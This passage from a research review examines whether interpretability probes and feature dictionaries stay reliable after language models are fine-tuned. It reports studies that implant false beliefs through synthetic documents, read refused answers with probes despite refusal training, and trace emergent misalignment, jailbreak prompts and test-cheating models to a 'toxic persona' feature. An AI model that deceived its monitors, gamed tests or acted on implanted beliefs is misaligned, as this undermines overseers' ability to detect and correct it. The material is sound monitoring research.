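Refusal and harmfulness are easy to confuse here, because Du and colleagues and Tsatsos both contrasted harmful with harmless prompts, and both studied Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version. Tsatsos found a rotation of 24 degrees (a cosine of 0.91), whereas Du and colleagues found a very low cosine. The two studies used different prompts, layers and activation scaling, and they also took activations from different points in the text. Tsatsos used the last tokens of the request. Du and colleagues could also use tokens after the request, in the part of the template where a chat model prepares its reply. The earlier activations may mainly reflect what the user has asked for, and the later ones may also reflect how the model will respond. Post-training teaches a base model new responses to harmful requests, so it would then be more likely to change the later activations.

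Laubrock found a similar contrast for authorship, a property unrelated to safety. Post-training left authorship information nearly unchanged at the positions of the text, but at the position where the answer begins, refitted probes did less well after post-training in four of the six model families. A new probe cannot repair this loss of legibility, but the loss is limited to that one position. A developer who wants a harm monitor to keep working after post-training might therefore do better to read the request than the start of the reply. One could test this by computing the harmful-minus-harmless direction at both places, using the same prompts and layer.

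### Estimates that chat models decline to give

Post-training can also teach a model to refuse questions without changing its representation of the subject. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, asked models for numerical estimates about countries, occupations, political figures and invented names. Chat models tend to refuse many of these questions, such as one about a country's average IQ. The probe only predicted which number a model would give, and these estimates should not be treated as facts.

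Shrivastava and Holtzman gave the base versions of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Yi-6B the neutral prompt "This document describes" followed by the name. They fitted a linear regression from the last token's activation to the number the base model had given when asked. They then applied the regression to the instruction-tuned model's activations and correlated its predictions with the numbers that model gave in response to prompts designed to get past refusals.

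For many attributes, the base model's probe predicted these numbers about as well as a probe refitted on the instruction-tuned model. Results were best for countries. The base model's probe was often clearly worse for political figures and invented names, but in many of these cases the refitted probe was poor too. When both are poor, there is little sign that post-training moved the information, because the instruction-tuned model may have no stable linear representation of the attribute. An invented name, for instance, gives a model little to base an estimate on.

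This test is stricter than Tsatsos's because the correct answers change along with the model. Whether a request is harmful doesn't depend on the model version, but two versions may estimate a country's average IQ differently, so a frozen probe could do worse even if the activations had not changed. The test is also more lenient, because doubling every prediction would leave the correlation the same. Successful transfer therefore shows that the order and relative spacing of the estimates carried over, but not that a given probe output still corresponds to the same estimate.

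### A truth probe through further training

Models often receive more training after post-training. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, measured how this further training affects a frozen truth probe. They fitted probes on the ordinary post-trained versions of Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B, using 1,600 true and false statements about translations, numbers, cities and general facts. They then instilled false beliefs by training the models on synthetic documents, such as news articles and company reports, about an invented AI company whose model has an unusual habit.

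The researchers compared two ways of doing this. In direct training, they trained the post-trained model on the documents. In grafting, they trained the base model on the documents and added the resulting change in weights to the post-trained model. The table shows the frozen probe's AUC on Qwen3-14B, averaged over document sets about four habits.

| Test | Unmodified model | After grafting | After direct training |
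|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated facts, plain text | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Unrelated facts, chat format | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Whether an entity is real, fictional or made up | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The third test included statements that a given entity exists in the real world. The entities included real ones like Marie Curie, fictional ones like Sherlock Holmes, and names the researchers had made up. Direct training lowered the probe's score by 19 points on this test but by only 2 to 8 on unrelated facts. The largest drop was on the topic closest to the documents, which had presented an invented company as real.

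However, the probe may still be working correctly. After direct training, Qwen also answered differently when asked whether entities were real. In one measure, the probability it gave that the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, was real rose from 3 to 53 per cent. If the model now represents fictional companies as more real, an accurate truth probe should give them higher scores, which would lower its AUC against the true labels. A frozen probe's AUC can therefore fall either because the model's beliefs changed or because the direction that represents truth changed. Refitting the probe on statements whose truth the model still judges correctly would help to distinguish the two.

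On Llama-3.3-70B, by contrast, the frozen probe's AUC for entities fell only from 0.84 to 0.82 after direct training, less than its AUC for unrelated facts in chat format, which fell from 0.98 to 0.94. But the average gap between its scores for real and made-up entities shrank from 29 to 11 percentage points. The probe still usually ranked real and made-up entities in the right order, but a threshold set on the unmodified model might no longer separate them.

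Further training can also raise a frozen probe's score, so damage to a probe does not simply accumulate with each stage. In one follow-up stage, Nutter and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen models on conversations in which the assistant mostly hid its new habit. The AUC for entities rose to about 0.91 with either method, above the unmodified model's 0.84.

### What predicts whether a probe survives

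These results suggest that a probe is more likely to degrade when post-training targets its concept. Refusal is an explicit aim of post-training, and its direction changed more than that of truthfulness. In Qwen3-14B, the same probe degraded most when the new documents were related to its subject, although Llama-3.3-70B did not show this pattern. But the target has to be defined narrowly, because training can change a model's response while leaving most of the information behind it intact. For example, chat models learn to refuse questions about the average IQ of a country, but Shrivastava and Holtzman could still often predict the answers with a probe from the base model.

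A concept's direction can also rotate a long way when training doesn't target that concept. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from the XSTest prompts, using distinctions unrelated to safety. Thirty-five came from dividing the eight groups of prompts into two sets of four in every possible way. The other three depended on whether a prompt began with "How", contained a capitalised word after the first, or was longer than the median. Under distillation, the safety direction rotated slightly more than all 35 group directions in three model families and slightly less in the fourth, with a margin of about one degree. The direction for prompt length rotated more than the safety direction in every family. A rotation of 30 degrees is therefore ordinary under distillation and isn't evidence that training targeted safety. Tsatsos reports these controls only for distillation, so the same comparison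 is still missing for instruction tuning, where safety training is more common.

Beyond the lightest cases, the amount of training is a poor predictor of how far a frozen probe falls behind a refitted one. Tsatsos also examined models trained from the same bases with reinforcement learning alone. Their activations had a cosine of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, and the frozen probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002, but these models had changed too little to test the probe much. Among the models that had changed more, distillation turned the safety direction by 33 degrees on average and instruction tuning by 23. Yet frozen probes fell behind refitted ones by similar amounts, 0.019 on the distilled models and 0.021 on the instruction-tuned ones.

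Nutter and colleagues varied the size of the LoRA adapter, which limits how complex a change training can make. For one set of documents, increasing the adapter's rank to 256 lowered the AUC on unrelated facts from 0.835 to 0.813 after direct training. Repeating the original run with two other random seeds gave 0.827 and 0.842, so most of the difference could be due to chance. The starting point of training mattered more. Grafted models learned from the same documents and kept an AUC of 0.91 to 0.93 in all of these variants.

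There is less evidence on whether the topic of the training documents matters. Nutter and colleagues trained models on documents about four habits. After direct training on Qwen, the frozen probe's AUC on unrelated facts in chat format was 0.93 for self-promotion, 0.92 for caring about animal welfare, 0.84 for excessive optimism and 0.91 for hard-coding the answers to software tests. On Llama, the AUC was lowest for the documents about software tests, at 0.91, and was 0.94 for those about optimism. Topic may matter within one model, but the order of the topics differed between the two. Format had a clear effect: adding a special tag to the front of every document, with the text otherwise unchanged, raised the average AUC on Qwen after direct training from 0.90 to 0.97. A difference between two training sets therefore cannot be attributed to topic unless their formats match. The tag also made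 the models show their new habits less, so the training may simply have had less effect in ordinary conversation.

The mathematics family in Tsatsos's table might suggest that domain matters. Its instruction-tuned version, also a mathematics model, had a safety direction that turned by 34 degrees, compared with 17 to 24 in the other instruction-tuned models. It was also the only instruction-tuned model on which the frozen probe lost accuracy on XSTest. On OR-Bench, refitted probes scored higher on six of the eight successors than on their base models, and both exceptions are in the mathematics family.

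But this is one family out of four, and the differences in accuracy are small. The loss on XSTest was 0.006, with a nominal margin of 0.028, and the OR-Bench shortfalls were 0.001 and 0.012. The mathematics base model had the lowest AUC of the four on XSTest but the second-highest on OR-Bench, so there is little reason to think that mathematical training had obscured harmfulness. This model is also the smallest of the four, and its developers changed the pretraining data as well as the post-training. It would be fairer to compare it with the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version, which are the same size and from the same developer, although the two families would still differ in more than the subject of their training data.

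## Experiments that vary the training data

Released models rarely differ only in their training data, so comparisons of the public code and mathematics models, or of the mathematics family in Tsatsos's table, could not show whether the domain of the training data matters. Researchers who do the fine-tuning themselves can start every run from the same checkpoint and choose the data. Most of them have studied what a dataset changes inside a model, which gives only indirect evidence about whether the model's internal representations become harder to read.

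### Four tasks from one checkpoint

Chopra fine-tuned a separate copy of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on each of four tasks. The first was language inference, which means judging how two sentences are related, for example whether one follows from the other. The second was grade-school math, using problems with worked solutions. The third was refusing harmful requests, and the fourth was calling software tools by writing JSON, a structured data format. The first three runs used 2,000 examples each, but the tool run used only 50.

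Chopra used Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries fitted on the starting checkpoint and never refitted them. After every 400 training examples, Chopra ran 100 held-out examples of the same task (13 for tool calls) through the model. For each token, one cosine similarity compares the activations before and after training, and another compares the feature strengths before and after. The table gives the average similarities at the end of each run, using dictionaries with 262,144 features.

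| Training task | Examples | Activation cosine, layer 22 | Feature cosine, layer 7 | Feature cosine, layer 13 | Feature cosine, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference | 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 2,000 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
| Refusals | 2,000 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |
| Tool calls | 50 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.873 |

At layers 7 and 13, every activation cosine was above 0.99. The features changed quickly at first. In the three longer runs, 59 to 81 per cent of the final drop at layer 22 happened in the first 400 examples.

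Judging by the last column, training on language inference seems to do the most damage and training on tool calls the least. The tool run had a fortieth of the examples, which may be why it did less damage. However, the amount the activations moved doesn't explain the ranking. At layer 22, the tool model's activations moved by about 22 per cent of their length, compared with 20 per cent for the refusal model, yet the tool model's features changed much less.

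One possible reason is that Chopra tested each model on its own task, so the text changes whenever the model does. Tool calls are full of brackets and field names that recur in every example, and the features for such tokens may be strong and stable regardless of training. This is a serious confound, because Galichin and colleagues found that a change of text can affect a dictionary more than post-training does. Running all four models on all four sets of test examples would remove it without any new training, and would show whether the language-inference model stands out on text unrelated to language inference.

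Other differences are harder to correct afterwards. Two thousand worked solutions and two thousand sentence pairs contain different numbers of tokens, so the amount of training differs even when the number of examples is equal. Chopra ran each task only once, and a rerun might give different figures. The starting checkpoint was already a chat model, and its post-training had probably included mathematics problems and refusals. If some of the new responses were close to what the model would have written anyway, it would have learned less from them. The four datasets might rank differently if training started from the base model.

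Chopra also tried to identify which features changed. The method finds the main directions in which fine-tuning moved the activations, pushes the starting model's activations one standard deviation along each direction, and records which features switch on or off. For each direction that switched unusually many features, Chopra looked up published descriptions of the ten features that switched most often. A language model then sorted them into seven categories, such as code, reasoning and safety.

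At layer 22, code features made up four of the ten switched features for language inference and five of the twenty for mathematics, though neither task involves programming. Chopra concludes that fine-tuning also disturbs features unrelated to its goal. That may be right, but the samples are small, and there is no baseline for how common code features are in the whole dictionary. The code category includes technical documentation and HTML. If it made up a quarter of the dictionary, a random draw of twenty features would contain five code features on average.

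A second conclusion, that safety training acts on earlier layers than other training, has weaker support. The refusal run produced 30 switched features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, while the mathematics run produced 10 and 20. Chopra looked up ten features for each direction that passed the cut-off, so the refusal result rests on only three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The feature cosines do not support the conclusion, since the refusal model's features changed slightly less at layer 7 than those of the mathematics and language-inference models.

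These measurements don't establish that any model became harder to interpret. As with the truth probe that Nutter and colleagues tested, the readings may have changed because the tool is out of date or because the model now processes the text differently. Separating the two cases would require checking whether features still match their descriptions in the fine-tuned model, or fitting a new dictionary and comparing.

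### Reading the change itself

A large change inside a model can be easy to read even when nobody knows what the model was trained on. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* introduces a tool for this, the Activation Difference Lens. The researchers run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same 10,000 web texts, which have nothing to do with the fine-tuning data. At the middle layer, they average the difference between the two models separately for each of the first five token positions $j$:

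$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i}\big(h^{\mathrm{tuned}}_j(x_i) - h^{\mathrm{original}}_j(x_i)\big).$$

Averaging the differences across texts removes what depends on any particular text and keeps what fine-tuning added to all of them. The researchers decode this average in three ways. First, they apply the logit lens to it. Second, they use a technique called Patchscope, in which the model processes a prompt of words each followed by a copy, such as "man → man". Replacing the last activation with the average difference pushes the model toward copying whatever the difference represents. Third, they add the difference to the model's activations while it answers ordinary requests and observe how the answers change.

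For a small Gemma model trained on documents with false baking tips, Patchscope's top word was "Culinary", and the altered answers became cake recipes. For a Qwen model that had acquired a preference for cats by training only on sequences of numbers, the top words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models built on seven chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, six to play a word-guessing game, and one to love cats. At the most informative position, 20 to 80 per cent of Patchscope's top 20 words were relevant to the training topic, depending on the model and the type of training. The researchers gave the readings to an AI agent, which could also ask the models five questions. It identified the broad aim of the training for 91 per cent of the models, compared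 with 39 per cent for an agent that could ask 50 questions but did not have the readings.

The shift seems to arise because every training document has the same theme. A constant bias towards baking helps the model predict baking documents, whatever their specific content. To test this explanation, the researchers reset only one component of the fine-tuned model's activations, the one along the shift, to its original value. This worsened predictions on the training documents in all three models tested. It improved predictions on unrelated text in a Qwen and a Llama model, as expected if the shift is a form of overfitting. The Gemma model was an exception, but its activations had changed so much that resetting almost any direction did some harm.

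### A readable change and a readable model

The success of the Activation Difference Lens shows that narrow training makes the difference between two checkpoints readable, but this has little to do with how well a tool picks out a concept in the new checkpoint. If fine-tuning only adds the same vector to every activation, all of a linear probe's scores shift by the same amount, and refitting the offset corrects for that. The probe can then read its concept as well as before, even if the added vector clearly decodes as "cake". The cake signal can't help decide which texts are about cake, because it is present in all of them.

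Real fine-tuning also makes changes that vary from text to text, and these are much harder to find. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that existing crosscoder training methods are not sensitive enough to recover the subtle shifts that narrow fine-tuning causes. Both results can hold for the same model because averaging over thousands of texts brings out a constant shift clearly, whereas a crosscoder has to represent everything else in the activations as well, and representing a small change does little to reduce its reconstruction error.

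How easily the change can be read also depends more on how uniform the training data are than on their subject. The same researchers compared the base and chat versions of three models and found no clear trace of chat training, though one model had a few possibly relevant Chinese phrases at a single position. They also examined three versions of a Qwen vision-language model, specialised respectively in biomedical images, food and satellite images. These subjects are at least as distinctive as cake baking, but the training examples are much less alike, and the trace was faint. The agent could still work out the training in some cases. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the agent could only exchange text with models trained to interpret images.

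A narrow final stage of training can also obscure the effects of earlier stages. For two of the chat models, the researchers measured the difference from the base model instead of the chat model, so it covered all of post-training as well as the false documents. The agent identified the false documents about equally well with either comparison. Someone who reads a difference like this may therefore learn mostly about the final dataset and very little about the post-training that turned the base model into an assistant.

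### Diluting the data

To test the role of uniformity directly, the researchers added between 4,000 and 80,000 general web texts to 40,000 documents about a false fact. They trained Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B on these mixtures. Even the smallest addition substantially weakened the trace. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade was no higher than the level for naming the rough topic. With twice as much web text, adding the difference to the activations barely moved the answers towards the training topic. In Qwen, though, a few relevant words always remained.

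Because the extra text was added to the original documents, the most diluted models trained for three times as many steps. Longer training should normally leave a stronger trace, so the number of steps is unlikely to explain the weaker one. The starting checkpoint and the false documents were also held fixed, so this is good evidence that the composition of the training data itself affects at least how readable the change is.

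The trace can weaken for two reasons. First, the model may have learned less. In Llama, even the smallest amount of web text brought the trace down to the level of the controls, but the model also believed the false facts less. Training Qwen on fewer documents had the same two effects. In such cases, a weak trace accurately indicates weak learning. The second and more worrying possibility is that the model may have learned the behaviour without the constant shift. When the researchers mixed ordinary chat data into training sets of harmful advice about finance, medicine and sports, the trace became weaker, but the models still gave misaligned answers. How often they did so depended far more on the subject of the advice than on the mixing, so a weaker trace was not a reliable sign of a safer model in these experiments.

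The dilution experiments don't show how well other concepts can be read from the models' representations. If the constant-shift argument is right, a frozen monitor's threshold should hold up better in the diluted models, while refitted probes should do about equally well in all of them. Testing this would take only labelled prompts and the models the researchers have already trained.

### Bad advice in nine domains

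Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) varied the subject of the training data more systematically than anyone else discussed here. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they investigated why a model trained on a narrow set of bad answers can become malicious in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. For example, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money, after it had been trained on incorrect car maintenance advice.

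They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question, GPT-4o also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. A ninth domain consisted of programming tasks with secure or insecure code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on each version of each dataset. The starting checkpoint, the number of examples and the author of the responses, which usually change along with the domain, were therefore the same throughout.

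Wang and colleagues read the models with a single dictionary of 2.1 million features, fitted at the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model on pretraining text. They never refitted it, so it had to work across both GPT-4o's post-training and the extra fine-tuning. They measured how much each feature's average strength rose on 44 test prompts and took the 1,000 features with the largest rises. They then added each of these features' directions to GPT-4o's activations and kept the ten that made it most misaligned.

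Feature 10, called the "toxic persona", was the most important. In pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The increase in its activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one across all the domains. Several of the other ten features respond to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice, satire and sarcastic fictional characters.

The method partly produces this consistency, because Wang and colleagues ranked the features by their average rise over nine of the misaligned models. But they report that using a single misaligned model is enough to rank the most relevant features at the top. When they repeated the ranking on the training examples instead of the test prompts, the toxic persona feature and the three main sarcasm features ranked between 45th and 73rd out of 2.1 million.

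The features differed between datasets, but the kind of error accounted for much of the difference. Training on obviously wrong answers raised the activation of features for satire and for sarcasm in fiction, while training on subtly wrong answers raised one for understatement. The insecure-code models had the most unusual pattern. The domain could explain this, but their prompts also came from an older dataset and their responses from a separate procedure. Wang and colleagues consider these differences the likelier reason for the code models' lower rate of misalignment.

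Whether a person or a model wrote the training data may matter too. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on responses written by people, including vulnerable functions from public code repositories and poor answers to mathematics questions. These responses hardly activated the toxic persona feature, whereas GPT-4o's own insecure code and wrong mathematics answers did. The human-written sets also differ in content, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, knowing that a model was trained on insecure code is not enough to predict which features will change.

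### What the frozen dictionary could still read

The most useful result for legibility is that feature 10 seems to have kept its meaning. In the post-trained GPT-4o, it is most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to ignore its rules. Wang and colleagues tested it on 15,000 jailbreak prompts collected from the internet. The feature's peak activation distinguished jailbreaks that ask the model to play an unscrupulous character from ordinary instructions (AUC 0.96) and from other jailbreaks (AUC 0.93). Adding the feature's direction to GPT-4o's activations produced answers in the style of a comic villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations made them behave better.

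This is stronger evidence of transfer than a good reconstruction score, because it concerns what one feature responds to and what it does. But it is only one feature out of 2.1 million, and the researchers chose it because it turned out to be informative. They also note that they expected the representations to stay similar because their fine-tuning was brief, and that longer training might require crosscoders.

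Strengthening this feature directly lowers the loss in training on incorrect advice. When Wang and colleagues added its direction to the original GPT-4o, the model predicted all the sets of incorrect advice better and nearly all the sets of correct advice worse. The mechanism resembles the constant lean towards baking, in that one existing direction helps with every example and training makes use of it.

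They also varied the share of incorrect answers, keeping the total at 6,000 so that the amount of training stayed the same. Misaligned behaviour appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice was subtly wrong, but for insecure code it appeared only at 75 per cent. The toxic persona feature rose substantially at just 5 per cent in both domains, although the behavioural test found no misalignment at that level. The feature was also stronger in models trained to cheat on programming tests, which had a misalignment score of zero.

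The feature rises before the behavioural score partly because of how the two are measured. The feature's average strength can increase by any small amount, whereas the behavioural score counts only answers that a grader places in the top two of five levels of harm. A slight tendency towards harmful answers may therefore strengthen the feature long before it raises the score. This sensitivity also makes the feature useful as an early warning, provided that someone already knows which feature to monitor.

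Further training can reverse a change in behaviour before it fully reverses the change in the feature. After 35 steps of training on correct health advice, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.5 per cent of the time. Its toxic persona feature had weakened but was still above its original level.

None of these experiments measures whether an unrelated concept can be read equally well after training on law, mathematics or code. The models that Wang and colleagues trained on correct answers, as controls, would be well suited to testing this. The models share a starting checkpoint, the eight advice datasets have the same size and author, and bad behaviour doesn't complicate the comparison. Testing one set of frozen and refitted probes on models trained on each of the eight datasets, with the same neutral text, would come close to isolating the effect of subject matter.

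### Predicting the effects of a dataset

If the subject of a dataset determines which features change, we should be able to predict the changes before training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *SAE as a Crystal Ball* with the SAE-based transferability score, which is meant to predict how much fine-tuning on one subject will change a model's test results in others.

The score relies on an analogy between training on examples and putting examples in the prompt. Let $f_j(x)$ be the strength of feature $j$ on a question $x$, and $f_j(c, x)$ its strength when worked examples $c$ from the training set precede the question. Zhang and colleagues find the 100 features for which

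$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(f_j(c, x) - f_j(x))^2\big]$$

is largest, and call this set $D$. They then take questions $\tilde{x}$ and worked examples $\tilde{c}$ from the subject whose results they want to predict, and add up the shifts in the same features:

$$\mathrm{STS} = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\Big[\sum_{j \in D}\big(f_j(\tilde{c}, \tilde{x}) - f_j(\tilde{x})\big)^2\Big].$$

Suppose worked mathematics solutions mainly shift features for equations and units. If worked engineering solutions also shift these features, engineering gets a high score, and training on mathematics should affect it strongly. Law gets a low score if legal arguments don't shift them. A simpler version of the score uses the features' strength on the questions, without worked examples from the target subject. Neither version requires the fine-tuned model.

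Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on LIMO, a set of 817 mathematics problems. They compared the score with the change in accuracy on subjects from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. The correlation was 0.77 to 0.81 with worked examples and 0.60 to 0.90 with the simpler version. It was 0.77 when they trained Qwen on code and 0.71 when they trained it on conversations about health.

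These figures probably overstate how well the score correlates with the changes. Zhang and colleagues calculated them on the subjects with the largest and smallest changes and left out those in between. If the correlation over all 14 subjects were 0.6, keeping only the four largest and four smallest changes would typically raise it to about 0.7. One subject also stands out in every model. Gemma's result fell by 9.3 per cent in engineering and changed by less than 4 per cent in every other subject, so a score that did little more than single out engineering could correlate well. A rank correlation over all 14 subjects would be more convincing.

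The score also predicts the size of a change but not its direction. This mattered little after training on LIMO, because nearly every subject got worse, but it would matter for a dataset that helps some subjects and harms others. For reinforcement learning on mathematics, the score predicted little until Zhang and colleagues replaced the predicted features with those that had actually changed. Finding those features requires the trained model.

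They also used the score to choose extra training data. They added 220 examples from engineering and law to LIMO, divided in proportion to the two subjects' scores, and the resulting model did well in both. It gained 5.4 points on a separate mathematics test, compared with 6.6 for LIMO alone. But the model generated the extra answers before fine-tuning, so they may have helped partly by preserving the way it originally answered.

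The intermediate step is better evidence about legibility than the final score. After fine-tuning Qwen on LIMO, Zhang and colleagues applied the original dictionary to the new model and listed the 100 features that had changed most. Of these, 57 were among the 100 predicted from the prompt. The overlap was 62 for code and 57 for health. Two random sets of 100 from the dictionary's 28,672 features would share fewer than one on average. This much overlap would be unlikely if fine-tuning had scrambled what the features respond to, so a good part of the dictionary probably kept its meaning in all three domains.

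A prediction from the wrong domain would be a fairer baseline than random features, because some features may shift whenever a prompt becomes longer or an answer more detailed, and these would match for any dataset. One check suggests that subject matter also plays a part. Zhang and colleagues labelled features as mathematics, code or dialogue, then compared 100 mathematics features and 100 code features with the 500 features that LIMO's worked examples shifted most. Those 500 included 63 of the mathematics features and 7 of the code features.

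That seems to contradict Chopra, who found that mathematics training disturbed many features unrelated to mathematics. But the two studies chose and labelled features differently. Zhang and colleagues ranked features by how much examples in the prompt shifted them, and allowed only three labels. Chopra selected features using the directions in which training had moved the activations, and had a category for features that fitted no other label. So whether a dataset appears to change only features related to its subject depends partly on how researchers select and label them. Applying both selection procedures to the same fine-tuned model, with the same labels, would show how much of the disagreement is real.

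## Experiments that vary the training method

Most experiments that vary the training data use only SFT, but released models are often trained with other methods too. A simple program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem but not whether a reply is helpful, so developers often train mathematics models with RLVR and chat models with SFT and preference data. As a result, topic and training method usually change together in released models.

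To separate the effects of data and method, researchers need runs that share a base model and a set of problems but use different methods. This is hard to arrange because supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually trains the model on responses written by a person or another model, while in reinforcement learning (RL) the model learns from its own responses.

### SFT and RL on the same mathematics problems

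The closest attempt so far is *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* by Shi, Han and colleagues (2026). They trained each of two base models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B, on 47,000 mathematics problems, once with SFT and once with RL (GRPO). For SFT, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote worked solutions, and the researchers kept those with a correct final answer. For RL, the model being trained wrote eight solutions to each problem, and the reward depended only on the final answer. Both methods updated all the weights and went through the problems once.

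The table shows accuracy in per cent on competition mathematics (MATH500) and on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) and elementary science (SciQ).

| Model | MATH500 | CommonsenseQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 26.0 | 20.1 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT | 68.4 | 19.6 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, RL | 77.0 | 50.5 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 40.0 | 77.6 | 86.9 |
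| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 69.2 | 30.1 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL | 71.4 | 76.1 | 90.7 |

Both methods improved performance in mathematics, but only SFT made performance on other tasks much worse. Some of these differences may reflect how the model formats its answers more than what it knows. On CommonsenseQA, the base Qwen3-4B scored no better than the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five options, which is implausibly low for a model that gets 78.5 per cent on science questions.

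To find out what had changed inside the models, Shi and colleagues trained one crosscoder on the base model and the SFT model, and another on the base model and the RL model. A score called the normalised relative norm compares the sizes of a feature's directions $d_j$ in the two models:

$$\mathrm{NRN}_j = \frac{\lVert d_j^{\mathrm{tuned}} \rVert_1}{\lVert d_j^{\mathrm{base}} \rVert_1 + \lVert d_j^{\mathrm{tuned}} \rVert_1},$$

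where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. A feature that is equally large in both models scores 0.5. If its direction is four times as large in the tuned model, it scores 0.8, and if it has no direction in the base model, it scores 1.

With both methods, most features scored close to 0.5. But SFT produced a substantial number of features above 0.8, some near 1, and others near 0, which the SFT model had apparently dropped. RL produced very few at either end. The researchers found the same contrast when they started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

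Shi and colleagues also trained a single crosscoder on the base, SFT and RL models together, because features from two separate crosscoders are not automatically matched and so cannot show whether SFT and RL added the same ones. Their model attribution score divides the size of a feature's direction in one model by the sum of its sizes in all three. Sizes of 1, 4 and 1 in the base, SFT and RL models would give scores of 0.17, 0.67 and 0.17, while a fully shared feature would score a third in each. Again, many features belonged mainly to the SFT model and few to the RL model.

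To track the changes over time, the researchers also saved a checkpoint after each fifth of the training run, trained a new crosscoder on each checkpoint paired with the base model, and listed the 50 features with the highest relative norm. The SFT lists shared many features from early on, but consecutive RL lists had almost none in common until near the end. Shi and colleagues conclude that SFT quickly builds a fixed set of specialised features, whereas RL keeps adjusting and largely preserves the base model's representations.

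The timing result is hard to accept as it stands. Each checkpoint had its own crosscoder, and the paper does not explain how the researchers matched features between lists. Even with perfect matching, the RL lists might be unstable if RL leaves nearly every feature close to 0.5. Tiny differences would then determine the top 50, and a little noise in fitting the crosscoder could replace most of them.

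### What the crosscoder may add

The contrast in the final models is more robust, but the crosscoders were of the older kind, whose penalty produced many false chat-only labels in Minder and colleagues' work. A simplified calculation shows how the same penalty could mislead here. Suppose a concept adds a component of size $t$ to a model's activation, and the crosscoder rebuilds it with size $u$. With a penalty weight of 2, the value in the paper, training minimises

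$$(t - u)^2 + 2u,$$

which is smallest at $u = t - 1$. Every component therefore shrinks by 1, and any component smaller than 1 disappears. If a concept has size 1 in the base model and 3 in the SFT model, its true relative norm is 0.75, but the crosscoder rebuilds it with sizes 0 and 2, and it scores 1. A concept that SFT had merely strengthened would look entirely new.

This artefact affects both methods, but it exaggerates large changes in strength more than small ones. The crosscoders are therefore good evidence that SFT changed these models more than RL did, but much weaker evidence that SFT created new features. Minder and colleagues' check of such labels would help determine whether it did.

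Another design reserves part of the dictionary for each model, which only that model can read from or write to. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) applies this design to a model that had learned to use software tools through RL. The design removes the need for a cut-off on direction lengths. But a reserved part is likely to fill with features even if the model has no new concept, so each feature still needs checking.

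The choice of text probably also favoured the SFT model. Half of the text for the crosscoders was DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on mathematics, science and code, and the other half was general text. Reasoning models write similar long solutions, so much of the text resembled what SFT had taught. The text included none of the RL model's own solutions, where RL's changes might be most visible. Those changes may also be too subtle for the crosscoders to detect, since *Delta-Crosscoder* found standard crosscoders insensitive to small shifts.

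### Other models' text and larger steps

Shi and colleagues compared two models trained on the same problems but different solutions. They treat the data as the same and attribute the differences between the models solely to the training method, but the solutions could also have contributed. SFT raises the logit of each token it teaches in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token, so a token with a probability of 0.01 gets about ten times the push of one with a probability of 0.9. Another model's solutions will usually contain more of these low-probability tokens than a model's own. GRPO trains the model on tokens it chose itself. If all eight attempts at a problem are right, or all are wrong, no attempt's score differs from the group's average and the problem has no effect on training.

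The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, was also fifty times higher for SFT ($5 \times 10^{-5}$, against $10^{-6}$ for RL). Both values are typical of their methods, so the comparison fairly describes common practice. It does not show that learning from a reward is what preserves features, because small steps on familiar text might do the same. A useful follow-up would apply SFT to the base model's own correct solutions at each of the two learning rates. If this training left as few specific features as RL did, the reward would not be the explanation.

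DPO offers a partial test because, like SFT, it can learn from a fixed file of responses. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with SFT, with DPO, and with SFT followed by DPO. The data encouraged or discouraged either getting stuck in repetition or sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). For each fault, the researchers selected the MLP units whose activity best predicted it (26 for repetition and 92 for sycophancy) and found the main directions in which those units varied. They then measured how much these directions overlapped with the base model's, using the average squared cosine of the angles between the two sets, which is 1 if the sets span the same space. The overlap averaged 0.94 after DPO and 0.75 after SFT.

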